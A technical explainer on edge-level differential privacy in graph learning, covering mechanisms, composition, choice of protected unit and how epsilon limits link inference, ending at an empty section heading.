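# Edge-level differential privacy for graph learning: what it protects, what it leaves exposed, and how epsilon is chosen

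## How graph models use links, and what differential privacy is

Edge-level differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about computations on graphs, which are data that record links between entities. It limits how much a computation's output can depend on any single link, such as a friendship in a social network, a payment between two accounts, or a contact between two patients. To provide this guarantee, an algorithm adds random noise at some point between reading the raw graph and publishing the result. In graph learning, which trains machine learning models on graphs, the result can be a trained model, the model's predictions, or an altered copy of the graph.

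A number called epsilon, the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. With a small epsilon, one link can barely affect the output, but this requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Where the noise has to go depends on how the model uses links.

### A graph and a prediction task

Suppose a social network has 10,000 people and 50,000 friendships. In graph terms, each person is a node, each friendship is an edge, and two people who share an edge are neighbours. Each friendship connects two people, so the average person has 2 × 50,000 / 10,000 = 10 neighbours. There are 49,995,000 possible pairs of people, so the density (the share of pairs with an edge) is about one in a thousand.

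Software can represent the edges as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per person. The cell in row i and column j holds a 1 if persons i and j are friends and a 0 if they aren't. Because friendship is mutual, each edge puts a 1 in two cells, so the table has 100,000 ones among its 100 million cells.

Each person also has a list of numbers called features, such as age, years on the platform and posts per week, and a label to predict, such as whether the person will cancel a subscription. In node classification, a modeller knows the labels of some nodes, perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000, and trains a model to predict the rest. An ordinary neural network predicts each person's label from that person's features alone. A graph neural network (GNN) also uses data about the person's neighbours, which helps when friends tend to behave alike.

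### What a GNN layer does with an edge

A GNN consists of layers, and every layer gives each node a new vector of numbers in two steps. Aggregation combines the current vectors of the node's neighbours, for example by summing them. Then an update function, whose parameters the model learns in training, turns the combined vector into the node's new one. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, write layer $i$ for node $v$ as

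$$h_v^{(i)} = \mathrm{upd}\Big(\mathrm{agg}\big(\{h_u^{(i-1)} : u \text{ a neighbour of } v\}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(0)}$ is simply the node's features.

For example, suppose Ana is friends with Ben, and Ben is friends with Cleo. Each has a single feature, which is 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 4 for Cleo. Aggregation sums the neighbours' features, and the update halves the sum. In the first layer, Ben gets (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, while Ana and Cleo, whose only neighbour is Ben, each get 2 / 2 = 1. The table also shows what happens if Ben and Cleo are no longer friends.

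| | Features | Layer 1, both edges | Layer 1, no Ben–Cleo edge | Layer 2, both edges | Layer 2, no Ben–Cleo edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

After one layer only Ben and Cleo have changed. After two layers Ana has changed as well, although she has no link to Cleo and lost no friend. (Real layers use long vectors and a learned matrix, and many add the node's own vector to the sum. None of that alters the pattern.)

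In general, after K layers an edge influences every node within K steps, counting the edge itself as the first step. If everyone in the example network had exactly 10 friends and no two friends shared another friend, one friendship would affect 2 people after one layer, 20 after two and 182 after three. This growth is the main technical difficulty in the subject, because the noise has to cover everything the edge affects.

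In transductive learning, the model trains and predicts on the same graph. It learns from the 1,000 labelled people and predicts for the other 9,000, using all 50,000 friendships throughout. In inductive learning, the model trains on one graph and predicts on another, such as the social network of a different city. Prediction therefore puts the training edges at risk in the transductive setting and the new city's edges at risk in the inductive one.

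A GNN can reveal a link because its prediction for a person depends on who that person's neighbours are. It uses the edges again whenever it makes a prediction, so adding noise only during training is not enough to protect them.

### The definition

Differential privacy compares what an algorithm does on two datasets that are identical except for one unit of data. For graphs that unit might be an edge or a whole person with all their edges; with edge-level privacy it is an edge. Call two graphs $G$ and $G'$ adjacent if one has a single edge that the other lacks. A randomised algorithm $M$, or mechanism, satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if for every pair of adjacent graphs and every set $S$ of possible outputs

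$$\Pr[M(G) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(G') \in S] + \delta .$$

The inequality must hold for every pair of adjacent graphs, including ones that look nothing like the real data, and it must still hold when $G$ and $G'$ are swapped. With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, an output that has a 10% chance without Ben and Cleo's friendship has at most a 27.2% chance with it, since e is about 2.72. With epsilon = 0.1, the maximum is 11.1%.

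Delta is a small allowance for failure, but even a small value can be too large. Suppose a mechanism prints each friendship with probability one in a thousand and otherwise prints nothing. It satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.001, yet it exposes about 50 real friendships on the example network. The standard advice, given in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017), is to set delta far below one over the number of contributors to the data. With 50,000 protected edges, that means far below 0.00002. At delta = 0.000001, the same kind of mechanism would expose 0.05 friendships on average.

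### Sensitivity, and three ways to add noise

The noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the most it can change between two adjacent graphs. The total number of friendships has sensitivity 1. The list of all 10,000 friend counts has sensitivity 2, because a new friendship raises two counts by one each.

Some quantities that look harmless have much higher sensitivity. In *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) analyze the number of triangles, or trios of mutual friends. If two people who are not friends are both friends with everybody else, a friendship between them completes a triangle with each of the other 9,998 people, so the triangle count has sensitivity 9,998. The definition covers this worst case even though the example network would contain only about 167 triangles if its friendships were random, and a typical new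 friendship would complete none.

The **Laplace mechanism** adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak and exponentially thinning tails, at a scale of sensitivity divided by epsilon. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) described it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper. Shifting the peak by a distance s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{s/\text{scale}}$. Adding or removing one link shifts the peak by at most the sensitivity, so the factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For the friendship count at epsilon = 0.5, the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8, negligible against a true value of 50,000. For the triangle count at the same epsilon, the scale is 9,998 / 0.5 = 19,996, so the noise would usually be far larger than the true value of 167.

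The **Gaussian mechanism** draws noise from a normal distribution instead. It measures sensitivity $\Delta$ as the straight-line distance one edge can move the output, whereas the Laplace mechanism adds up the sizes of the changes in all the entries. For epsilon below 1, a standard deviation $\sigma$ above $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta/\varepsilon$ is enough. At epsilon = 0.5 and delta = 0.000001, that comes to 10.6 for the friendship count, much more noise than Laplace needs. Gaussian noise does better on long vectors. If one edge can shift each of 100 entries by 0.1, the changes add up to 10 but the straight-line distance is only 1, so Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of 28.3 per entry and Gaussian noise still needs 10.6. Gaussian noise suits GNNs because they aggregate long vectors. However, delta can never be zero, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit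 in the tails of a normal distribution.

**Randomised response** handles yes-or-no data, such as one cell of the adjacency matrix. It reports the true value with probability p and the opposite value otherwise, and its epsilon is ln(p / (1 − p)). With p = 0.75, a reported "yes" is three times as likely when the true value is yes as when it is no, so epsilon is ln 3, about 1.10.

### What happens over several steps

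Training a model involves many computations on the same graph, so the rules for combining guarantees matter as much as the mechanisms do.

Post-processing a differentially private result does not weaken its privacy guarantee. Once the noisy friendship count is released, anyone can round it or divide it by 49,995,000 to estimate the density, and an epsilon of 0.5 stays 0.5. This holds only if the later computation does not use the original graph again. A GNN that was trained privately but uses the true edges to make a prediction breaks this condition. Sajadmanesh and colleagues call the protection needed for this second use inference privacy.

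Under sequential composition, the epsilons and deltas of analyses run on the same data add up. A friendship count released at epsilon = 0.5 and a list of friend counts released at epsilon = 0.5 have a total epsilon of 1.0. Nissim and colleagues note that this holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Parallel composition applies when releases use separate pieces of the data, and the total epsilon is then the largest one used. If one analyst publishes the number of friendships among people under 40 at epsilon = 0.5, and another does the same for people of 40 and over, the total is still 0.5, because no friendship belongs to both groups. This rule is easy to misapply to graphs. The friendship between Ben and Cleo appears in both his friend count and hers, so friend counts are not separate pieces of data, and publishing everyone's count at epsilon = 0.5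 gives a total of 1.0.

Simple addition overstates the loss badly when there are many steps. Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced, gives tighter totals. Where the ordinary definition bounds the worst ratio between the probabilities of an output on two adjacent graphs, the Rényi version bounds an average of that ratio raised to a power $\alpha > 1$, the order:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim M(G')}\!\left[\left(\frac{\Pr[M(G)=x]}{\Pr[M(G')=x]}\right)^{\alpha}\right] \le \rho .$$

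(For continuous outputs the probabilities are densities.) Losses $\rho$ at the same order simply add. A Gaussian release costs $\rho = \alpha\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and at the end of the computation a single formula converts the total back:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

The analyst may pick whichever order gives the smallest epsilon.

Suppose someone publishes 100 statistics about the network, each with sensitivity 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50, and wants an overall delta of 0.000001. Under plain sequential composition, each release gets a delta of 0.00000001 and an epsilon of 0.122, for a total epsilon of 12.2. Under the Rényi rule, the total is $\rho = 100\,\alpha/5000 = 0.02\,\alpha$, and at order 27 epsilon is 0.54 + 13.8/26, or about 1.07. Only the method of calculating epsilon differs, so two papers may report different epsilons for much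 the same protection.

Even 1.07 is an overestimate, since a sharper conversion gives 0.91 at the same order. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both this conversion and the one above. Such conversions always overestimate somewhat, according to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), and numerical methods that skip the Rényi step can give still lower values.

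### From graph statistics to GNNs

Edge-level privacy predates the popularity of GNNs by several years. Nissim and colleagues first presented their work at a conference in 2007. They treated each entry of the adjacency matrix as something one individual reports, which effectively made the edge the protected unit. They showed how to release the triangle count and the cost of a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of edges that connects every node). In the worst case, a single edge can change the triangle count greatly, so they scaled the noise to the graph at hand. The amount of noise can itself leak information, so they based it on a "smooth sensitivity" that changes only gradually from one graph to the next.

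Hay and colleagues studied the distribution of friend counts in 2009. *Enabling Accurate Analysis of Private Network Data* (Hay, 2010) includes that work and formally defines privacy for single edges, groups of k edges and whole nodes. It also explains that replacing names with random identifiers often fails to protect people, because an attacker who knows a little about the pattern of links around a person can identify them. Hay's method for friend counts sorts the counts, adds Laplace noise, and then finds the closest list that is still in sorted order. Many people have the same number of friends, so the sorted list has long flat stretches where this last step, a form of post-processing, cancels much of the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee.

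Researchers began applying differential privacy to GNNs around 2021. *LinkTeller* (2021) presented a link inference attack, which recovers edges from a model's outputs. The same team proposed two defences that perturb the adjacency matrix before an ordinary GNN trains on it, one with randomised response and the other with Laplace noise. In 2022, Sajadmanesh and colleagues added noise inside the aggregation step instead. *Sok* (Mueller, Usynin and colleagues, 2022) selected 51 studies of differential privacy on graphs from 2007 to early 2022 and found GNNs underrepresented. It also found that papers on GNNs often did not specify whether their guarantee covered an edge, a node or an entire graph.

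## Deciding what counts as one protected unit, and who sees the output

An epsilon has no meaning until someone states which pairs of graphs it compares. Write a graph as $G=(V,E,X,Y)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of edges, $X$ the features and $Y$ the labels. Under edge-level privacy, $G$ and $G'$ are adjacent when

$$V=V',\qquad X=X',\qquad Y=Y',\qquad |E \,\triangle\, E'| = 1,$$

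where $E \,\triangle\, E'$ is the set of edges that one graph has and the other lacks.

Nodes, features and labels are identical in both graphs, so the privacy inequality puts no limit on what an output reveals about them. A program that prints the name, age and label of all 10,000 people satisfies edge-level privacy at epsilon = 0, because its output doesn't depend on friendships. *EdgeRefine* (2026) points out that the guarantee for the one edge that differs holds even against an adversary who has the rest of the graph and outside information.

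### What one edge stands for

On a service where Ana can follow Ben without Ben following her, each follow is a directed edge and fills one cell of the adjacency matrix. Sajadmanesh and colleagues define edge-level privacy on directed graphs of this kind. A mutual friendship stored in the same format takes two directed edges, so a guarantee of epsilon = 1 per directed edge, with delta = 0, gives only epsilon = 2 for the friendship. (Gaussian noise on the sums over neighbours has to grow by just √2 to make up for this, as a later section shows.)

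Emails and payments raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose Ana has sent Ben 200 emails. If each email is an edge, epsilon = 1 per edge allows a privacy loss of up to 200 for the fact that they correspond at all. Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, train models on data attached to edges and assume that each pair's records are combined into one. This grouping doesn't change their node-level guarantee, but it matters a lot at the edge level, because the protected unit becomes the whole correspondence instead of one email. The combined record's influence also needs a cap, because if an edge's weight is the number of emails, removing that edge can change a sum by 200 instead of 1. Grouping by pairs still doesn't help with an email thread among five people, which is one event but links ten pairs.

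In some graphs, an edge doesn't represent a relationship between people. Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested their method on a Reddit graph whose nodes are posts, with an edge between two posts if the same user commented on both. A user who commented on 20 posts can account for 190 edges, so an edge-level guarantee hides the link between one pair of posts but doesn't hide the user. In their Amazon graph, an edge joins two products that customers buy together and doesn't belong to any particular person.

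Neighboring graphs can be defined as differing by one added or removed edge, or by one edge replaced with another. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a mechanism with epsilon = 1 for additions and removals has epsilon of at most 2 for replacements (with delta = 0). *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2023) calls the two versions equivalent up to a factor of two, but a guarantee for replacements does not imply one for additions and removals. Two graphs that differ by a replacement have the same number of edges, so a program that prints the exact edge count has epsilon = 0 under replacement but no finite epsilon under addition and removal.

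### One person's links taken together

Edge-level privacy allows an output to reveal a lot about a person's full set of links. Group privacy bounds how much by applying the definition repeatedly, one edge at a time.

Suppose Dana has 20 friends, and a mechanism protects each friendship with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0. Removing one friendship can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e, so removing all 20 can change it by at most a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, for an overall epsilon of 20. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance if Dana had no friends could have a 49% chance given her actual list. A particular mechanism may leak much less, but the edge-level guarantee alone does not give a tighter bound.

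A nonzero delta makes it worse. Each step adds another delta, and the steps around it multiply what it added:

$$\Pr[M(G)\in S] \le e^{20}\,\Pr[M(G_{-20})\in S] + (1+e+\dots+e^{19})\,\delta ,$$

where $G_{-20}$ is the graph without Dana's 20 friendships. The bracket is at most $20e^{19}$, or about 3.6 billion. With delta = 0.000001 the last term could be as large as 3,600. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality is true of every algorithm, including one that prints Dana's list of friends. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the general factor as $k\,e^{k\varepsilon}$ and notes that $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ can stand in for the leading $k$. That brings the added term down to about 280, which is still no promise at all.

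The general rule ignores how the mechanism works, and a direct calculation can give a much tighter bound. Suppose a mechanism adds one round of Gaussian noise to sums of unit-length vectors, with directed links. By the Rényi formula in the previous section, a standard deviation of 5.35 gives epsilon = 1 for one link at delta = 0.000001. If Dana follows 20 accounts, her vector enters 20 different sums. Removing all 20 follows changes each sum by at most 1, for a combined Euclidean distance of at most √20, and epsilon is about 4.7 at the same delta. But if 20 accounts follow Dana, all their vectors enter her own sum, which can change by up to 20, and epsilon is about 27. Anyone who publishes an edge-level epsilon for data about people should therefore also use the mechanism to calculate epsilon for all of a typical person's links.

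### Larger units

Researchers have defined several alternatives to the single edge as the protected unit. Each row of the table describes the only difference between two adjacent graphs.

| Unit | What may differ between adjacent graphs | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One edge | One edge | Features, labels, membership, a person's links as a set |
| Edge or attributes | One edge, or one person's features | Membership, a person's links as a set |
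| k edges | Up to k edges, anywhere | Features, labels, the links of people with more than k |
| Out-links | All outgoing links of one person | Features, links that others declare to that person |
| k-neighbour | One person's features and label, plus k entries each in their row and column of the adjacency matrix | Membership, the wider pattern of the person's links |
| Fixed graph | The data attached to all of one person's edges | Who is linked to whom |
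| Node | One person, with features, label and all edges | Only what the output would reveal without that person |

Hay's definition for k edges is the simplest extension. Mueller and colleagues explain that a person with fewer than k links gets about the same protection for those links as under node-level privacy, and a person with more gets less. With k = 20 in the example network, most people's friendships would be covered, but someone with 300 friends would remain exposed. Mueller and colleagues note one argument for accepting this, which is that people with very many links shape the graph so much that an analyst may be unable to measure it without exposing them.

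Node-level privacy covers everyone, but it is difficult because one person can change so much of the network. *Node-Private Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models* (2026) puts the maximum at n − 1 edges, which is 9,999 in the example network. A new person who befriends everybody could complete up to 49,995,000 triangles, while a single new friendship could complete up to 9,998. Practical methods therefore cap each person's links at some number D and scale the noise to D.

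Even "removing a person" has two meanings, and "node-level" privacy in a paper could refer to either. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with Twitter. If Alex deletes his account, he disappears from his followers' lists of the people they follow. If he only declines to take part in training, his own data is removed but other people's lists don't change. Hiding a deletion could mean hiding changes to every row in the data, because everyone might follow Alex. Xiang and colleagues also argue that having a Twitter account is rarely much of a secret. They design their method to hide participation instead.

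A privacy definition that leaves links out, as the fixed-graph unit does, can expose who talks to whom. Bobocea and Smith describe a messaging platform that trains a model to predict which users will talk to each other. An attacker asks for the scores of many pairs, ranks them, and reads one user's contacts from the top of the list. Fixed-graph privacy doesn't prevent this attack, which could work even if every message had the same text. Their own method is the first fully node-private version of gradient descent, for models that learn from data on edges. They tested it with a logistic regression and a small neural network on text, not a GNN. Its accuracy was close to that of the fixed-graph method, but training on a Reddit graph with 50,000 edges took about five hours instead of nine minutes.

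*Differentially Private Decoupled Graph Convolutions for Multigranular Topology Protection* (Chien, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines k-neighbour privacy, a level between edge and node privacy for cases where a person's attributes are more sensitive than their links. It always protects one person's features and label, and k sets how much of that person's link pattern it also protects. If the attributes stay fixed and only one entry in the person's row of the adjacency matrix changes, the definition reduces to edge-level privacy. Setting k to the number of nodes gives node-level privacy. Values in between can leave facts about combinations of links exposed. With k = 1, an adversary who can't tell whether Ana has a link to Ben, or whether she has one to Cleo, may still be confident that she has at least one of the two.

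In an ordinary GNN, a smaller k doesn't reduce the noise required, because replacing Ana's features changes the vector that enters each of her neighbours' sums. If that vector has length 1 and flips to its opposite, each sum moves by 2, and with D neighbours the total distance is 2√D even when k is 0. Chien and colleagues avoid this by never multiplying features by links. Their model learns a separate vector for each node under differential privacy, then sums those vectors over a person's links. The learned vectors are already private, so changing k links moves the result by at most √k.

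On a Facebook friendship graph at epsilon = 16, their model reached 80.9% accuracy for k = 1, 76.8% for k = 5, 68.7% for k = 25 and 56.7% for full node-level privacy. The GNN of Sajadmanesh and colleagues stayed at 51.6% in all four settings, barely above the 50.1% of a private model that used no links. On Cora, a citation graph, however, the model without links was more accurate even at k = 1, with 64.3% against 60.0%.

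### Turning an edge-level method into a node-level one

By group privacy, dividing epsilon by the largest number of edges a person could have gives node-level privacy from any edge-level mechanism. In the example network, that means dividing by about 10,000, which ruins the result. *N2E* (Hu, Ding and Dong, 2025) instead divides by a number close to the largest number of edges anyone in the graph actually has.

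The method first clips the graph so that nobody has more than τ links. Clipping is easy to get wrong. Suppose everyone has exactly 10 friends and the rule is to delete all the links of anyone with more than 10. If one newcomer befriends everybody, everyone now has 11 friends, and all 50,000 friendships disappear. Hu and colleagues instead put all edges in a fixed order and keep an edge only if it is among the first τ edges of both its endpoints. They show that adding or removing one person then changes at most τ + m edges of the clipped graph, where m is the number of people who had at least τ links before clipping. (Earlier work by others, which they credit, had the same clipping rule and bound.)

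If 60 people in the example network have 100 friends or more, clipping at 100 gives a bound of 160 edges. A node-level epsilon of 1 becomes 1/160 per edge, and the Laplace noise on the friendship count has a scale of 160 instead of 10,000. The best τ and the number 60 both depend on the private graph, so using them directly would leak information. Hu and colleagues' main contribution is a node-private procedure for choosing τ, which uses part of the privacy budget. In their experiments, the whole method cut the error by a factor of up to 2.5 for counting edges and up to 80 for the distribution of link counts.

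The group-privacy lemma in the paper multiplies delta only by the number of edges and omits the exponential factor from the Dana example. Because each edge gets such a small share of epsilon, the true delta is only at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the stated one, or 2.7 times at epsilon = 1. The per-edge budget is a larger obstacle for graph learning. Hu and colleagues tested graph statistics, not GNN training. Their per-edge budget of 1/160 is about 0.006, whereas Sajadmanesh and colleagues didn't go below 0.1 in their edge-level experiments.

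### What leaves the server

A guarantee covers only the outputs that its proof includes, and four kinds of release are common in graph learning.

If a company publishes only the trained weights, adding noise during training is enough. Chien and colleagues add that private weights are also enough for predictions on a separate new graph, provided the new graph needs no protection. If new people join the old graph instead, making predictions for them uses the training links again, so private weights are no longer enough.

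If a prediction interface adds fresh noise to each answer, 1,000 answers at epsilon = 0.1 each add up to a total epsilon of 100 under simple composition. Sajadmanesh and colleagues instead compute noisy sums once, store them, and answer every request from the stored copy. This is post-processing, so it adds no further privacy loss.

Chien and colleagues also consider people who request their own predictions. A prediction for Ana that hid all of her data would be useless to her, so their definition protects everyone except the person whose prediction the model returns. This suits an app in which users see only their own results. If anyone can request anyone's prediction, the definition doesn't limit what a stranger can learn about Ana by requesting hers.

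Some organisations share embeddings, the vectors that a GNN computes for each node, so that other teams can build on them. Node-level privacy suits this poorly because it requires Ana's vector to be nearly independent of her data, and Xiang and colleagues prove that such releases can't combine strong privacy with acceptable usefulness. Edge-level privacy lets her vector depend freely on her features and quite heavily on her links as a whole, as long as no single link affects it much.

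The broadest release is a noisy copy of the graph. Anyone can train any number of models on it without further privacy loss, but the noise in that one copy has to hide whether each of the 49,995,000 possible friendships exists.

### Whether the server is an adversary

So far the company has held the true graph and added noise to what it released, which is called central privacy. This protects Ana's friendships from customers, business partners and the public, but not from the company's own staff or a thief who copies the database.

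In local privacy, nobody collects the true graph. Ana's phone holds her row of the adjacency matrix and randomises it before sending anything, so the server receives only noisy reports. *A Crypto-Assisted Approach for Publishing Graph Statistics with Node Local Differential Privacy* (2022) defines the edge-level version as requiring that two rows that differ in one entry produce any given report with nearly equal probability. The node-level version requires this for any two rows.

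As with published friend counts, Ana's report and Ben's both depend on their friendship, so epsilon = 1 per report gives epsilon = 2 for the friendship. Mueller and colleagues attribute this result to Imola and co-authors. A protocol can avoid the doubling by having only one of the two report on each pair, but under any protocol Ben can still tell people that he and Ana are friends.

Local privacy also reduces accuracy. Suppose everyone in the example network adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to their number of friends, and the server sums the reports and halves the total to estimate the number of friendships. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 71. A trusted server could protect each friendship with the same epsilon of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.71. The local estimate's standard deviation is 100 times larger because it includes 10,000 independent noise terms, and the standard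 deviation of their sum grows with the square root of their number.

The gap between the local and central models can be wider for node-level privacy. In *Local Node Differential Privacy*, Raskhodnikova, Smith and colleagues (2026) prove that when nobody has more than D links, the error in counting edges must grow with the number of people n in the local model, but only with D in the central one. The gap isn't universal, since their local method for estimating the density of a purely random graph is nearly as accurate as is possible without any privacy.

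"Local" differential privacy doesn't always apply to edges. Mueller and colleagues describe a GNN in which people randomise their own features and labels, but the server knows every edge, so there is no edge-level protection.

### When the single edge is the right unit

Edge-level privacy suits a project if all of the following are true.

- Node features and labels are public or not sensitive. Sajadmanesh and colleagues set this condition and require node-level privacy where, for example, user profiles are private. In the example network, ages and subscription records would fail the test unless a separate mechanism protected them.
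- Being in the graph is not a secret. A contact graph that contains only patients with one disease fails, because membership gives away the diagnosis.
- One edge contains everything on record about one relationship, with a cap on its weight.
- The harm would come from exposing a particular link, not from the pattern of a person's links. Raskhodnikova and colleagues cite research in which people's social connections revealed their sexual orientation, and hiding one friendship at a time wouldn't prevent that. Links that occur together, such as those within a family, weaken the protection further.
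- The people in the graph accept that the operator holds the true links. Otherwise the noise has to go in before collection.
- The proof covers every output that leaves the server, including predictions made after training.

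## What a given epsilon promises about one link

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana and Ben are friends. The attacker already gives the friendship some probability, perhaps because Ana and Ben went to the same school, and updates it after seeing a released model or set of predictions. Epsilon limits the size of the update but not the starting probability, so the same epsilon can leave one friendship well hidden and another almost certain.

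### The limit on odds

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Let $G$ be the graph with Ana and Ben's friendship and $G'$ the same graph without it, and assume for now that the attacker knows every other friendship. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, an output $o$ changes the odds as follows:

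$$\text{odds after} = \frac{\Pr[M(G)=o]}{\Pr[M(G')=o]}\times \text{odds before}.$$

When delta is 0, the definition of differential privacy keeps the fraction between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every possible output. The odds after seeing the output are therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the odds before. In terms of probability, an attacker who starts at $p$ can end no higher than

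$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. If a mechanism keeps beliefs within these limits for every dataset, target and starting probability, it satisfies differential privacy with that epsilon.

The table applies the formula to two starting probabilities. The first, 0.1%, is the density of the example network, so it suits an attacker who knows nothing about Ana and Ben. The second, 50%, suits an attacker who already has good reason to suspect they are friends. The last column gives the largest rise from any starting probability, which Kazan and colleagues show occurs at $p = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon/2})$.

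| Epsilon | Odds grow by at most | From 0.1% to at most | From 50% to at most | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 0.16% | 62% | 44% to 56% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 0.27% | 73% | 38% to 62% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 0.73% | 88% | 27% to 73% |
| 4 | 54.6 times | 5.2% | 98.2% | 12% to 88% |
| 7 | 1,097 times | 52% | 99.9% | 2.9% to 97.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 95.7% | 99.995% | 0.7% to 99.3% |

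Some mechanisms reach these limits. With randomised response at p = 0.75, for example, a reported "yes" exactly triples the odds that the link exists. An attacker's belief can also fall. At epsilon = 1, it can drop from 50% to as low as 27%, which matters if the sensitive fact is that two people have no contact.

The epsilon in the table has to be the total for everything the company releases. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a service that publishes statistics every day, where each release has about the privacy loss of Gaussian noise scaled to seven times the sensitivity. One day's release reveals little. But for an attacker who starts out 50% confident, the upper limit on confidence rises to 83% after a week, 96% after a month, and more than 99% after 58 days. A friendship that lasts all year is in the data every day, like the year-long subscribers in their example.

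### What the attacker has to believe

The derivation assumed that the attacker knows all the other friendships. A real attacker has only guesses about them, so the probability of an output becomes an average over all the possibilities. Write $r$ for one possible version of the rest of the graph and $r+e$ for the same version with Ana and Ben's friendship added. Then

$$\Pr[o\mid\text{friends}]=\sum_r \Pr[r\mid\text{friends}]\,\Pr[M(r+e)=o]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\sum_r \Pr[r\mid\text{friends}]\,\Pr[M(r)=o].$$

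The last sum equals the probability of the output if Ana and Ben are not friends, provided that $\Pr[r\mid\text{friends}]$ equals $\Pr[r\mid\text{not friends}]$ for every $r$. This means that learning they are friends must not change what the attacker believes about anyone else's friendships. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, make the same assumption about people in a database. They consider it reasonable for cancer status in a large dataset, but not for a small dataset or for observations that depend on each other. Friendships depend on each other, and a later section covers what an attacker can gain from that.

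The starting probability must also be accurate for the final probability to match how often the attacker is correct. An attacker who wrongly starts at 50% for every pair in the network would end up at 73% for many pairs at epsilon = 1, but almost none of those pairs would be linked.

### The limit on a yes-or-no test

Another reading of epsilon needs no starting probability. Suppose the attacker has a test, which is a rule that answers "friends" whenever the output falls in some set $S$. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of that answer when Ana and Ben are friends, $\Pr[M(G)\in S]$. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of the same answer when they are not, $\Pr[M(G')\in S]$. Putting these into the definition gives

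$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

The definition also holds with the two graphs swapped, and for all the outputs outside $S$, so

$$1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR})+\delta .$$

If delta is ignored, no test with a 5% false-positive rate can detect an existing link more than 13.6% of the time at epsilon = 1. At epsilon = 4, that limit rises to 98.3%.

These rates can be misleading for a sparse graph. The example network has 49,945,000 pairs who are not friends, so a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate wrongly labels 49,945 of them as friends. At that false-positive rate and epsilon = 4, the true-positive rate is at most 5.46%, so the test finds at most 2,730 of the 50,000 real friendships. Of the pairs it labels as friends, at most 5.2% are correct, as in the table.

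*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inequality can also be used to calculate a lower bound on epsilon from a test's detection and false-positive rates. If a test detects a link 60% of the time with a false-positive rate of 10%, and delta is 0, the mechanism's epsilon must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. The audits in a later section use this bound.

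### Precision, and where it stops helping

*LinkTeller* contains a theorem about attackers who test many pairs at once. One party holds the links, trains a GNN with edge-level privacy, and answers prediction requests. The attacker picks a group of nodes and names the pairs within it that seem to be connected. The attack's precision is the share of named pairs that really are connected, and the theorem states that

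$$\text{precision}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times k ,$$

where $k$ is the density among the chosen nodes. The proof uses Bayes' rule. Before seeing any output, the attacker's probability for a random pair is $k$, and the output can multiply it by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With a density of 1%, keeping precision below 2% requires an epsilon of no more than ln 2, or 0.69.

For the example network, the theorem limits an attack's precision to 5.5% at epsilon = 4. The limit reaches 100% at epsilon = ln(1/density), about 6.9, and above that the theorem guarantees no protection. The odds formula is tighter and still gives a limit of 50% at epsilon = 6.9. But random guessing would be right about one pair in a thousand, so an attack with 50% precision would be a serious leak.

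The theorem assumes that the graph's owner draws the graph uniformly at random from all possible graphs on the given nodes. Taken literally, each pair would then be linked with probability one half. The bound makes sense if $k$ is instead the attacker's correct starting probability that any given pair is linked, and links are independent, as in the derivation above.

Because $k$ is the density among the nodes the attacker chose, the limit on the attacker's precision can be very different for different people under the same model. The *LinkTeller* experiments include a graph of Russian users of Twitch, a streaming service. In a sample of users with few friends, 0.017% of pairs were friends, and in a sample of users with many friends, 1.4% were. At epsilon = 3 the limit is 0.34% for the first group and 28% for the second. The theorem gives no limit above an epsilon of about 8.7 for the first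 group and 4.3 for the second.

### Why a sparse graph makes a large epsilon look safe

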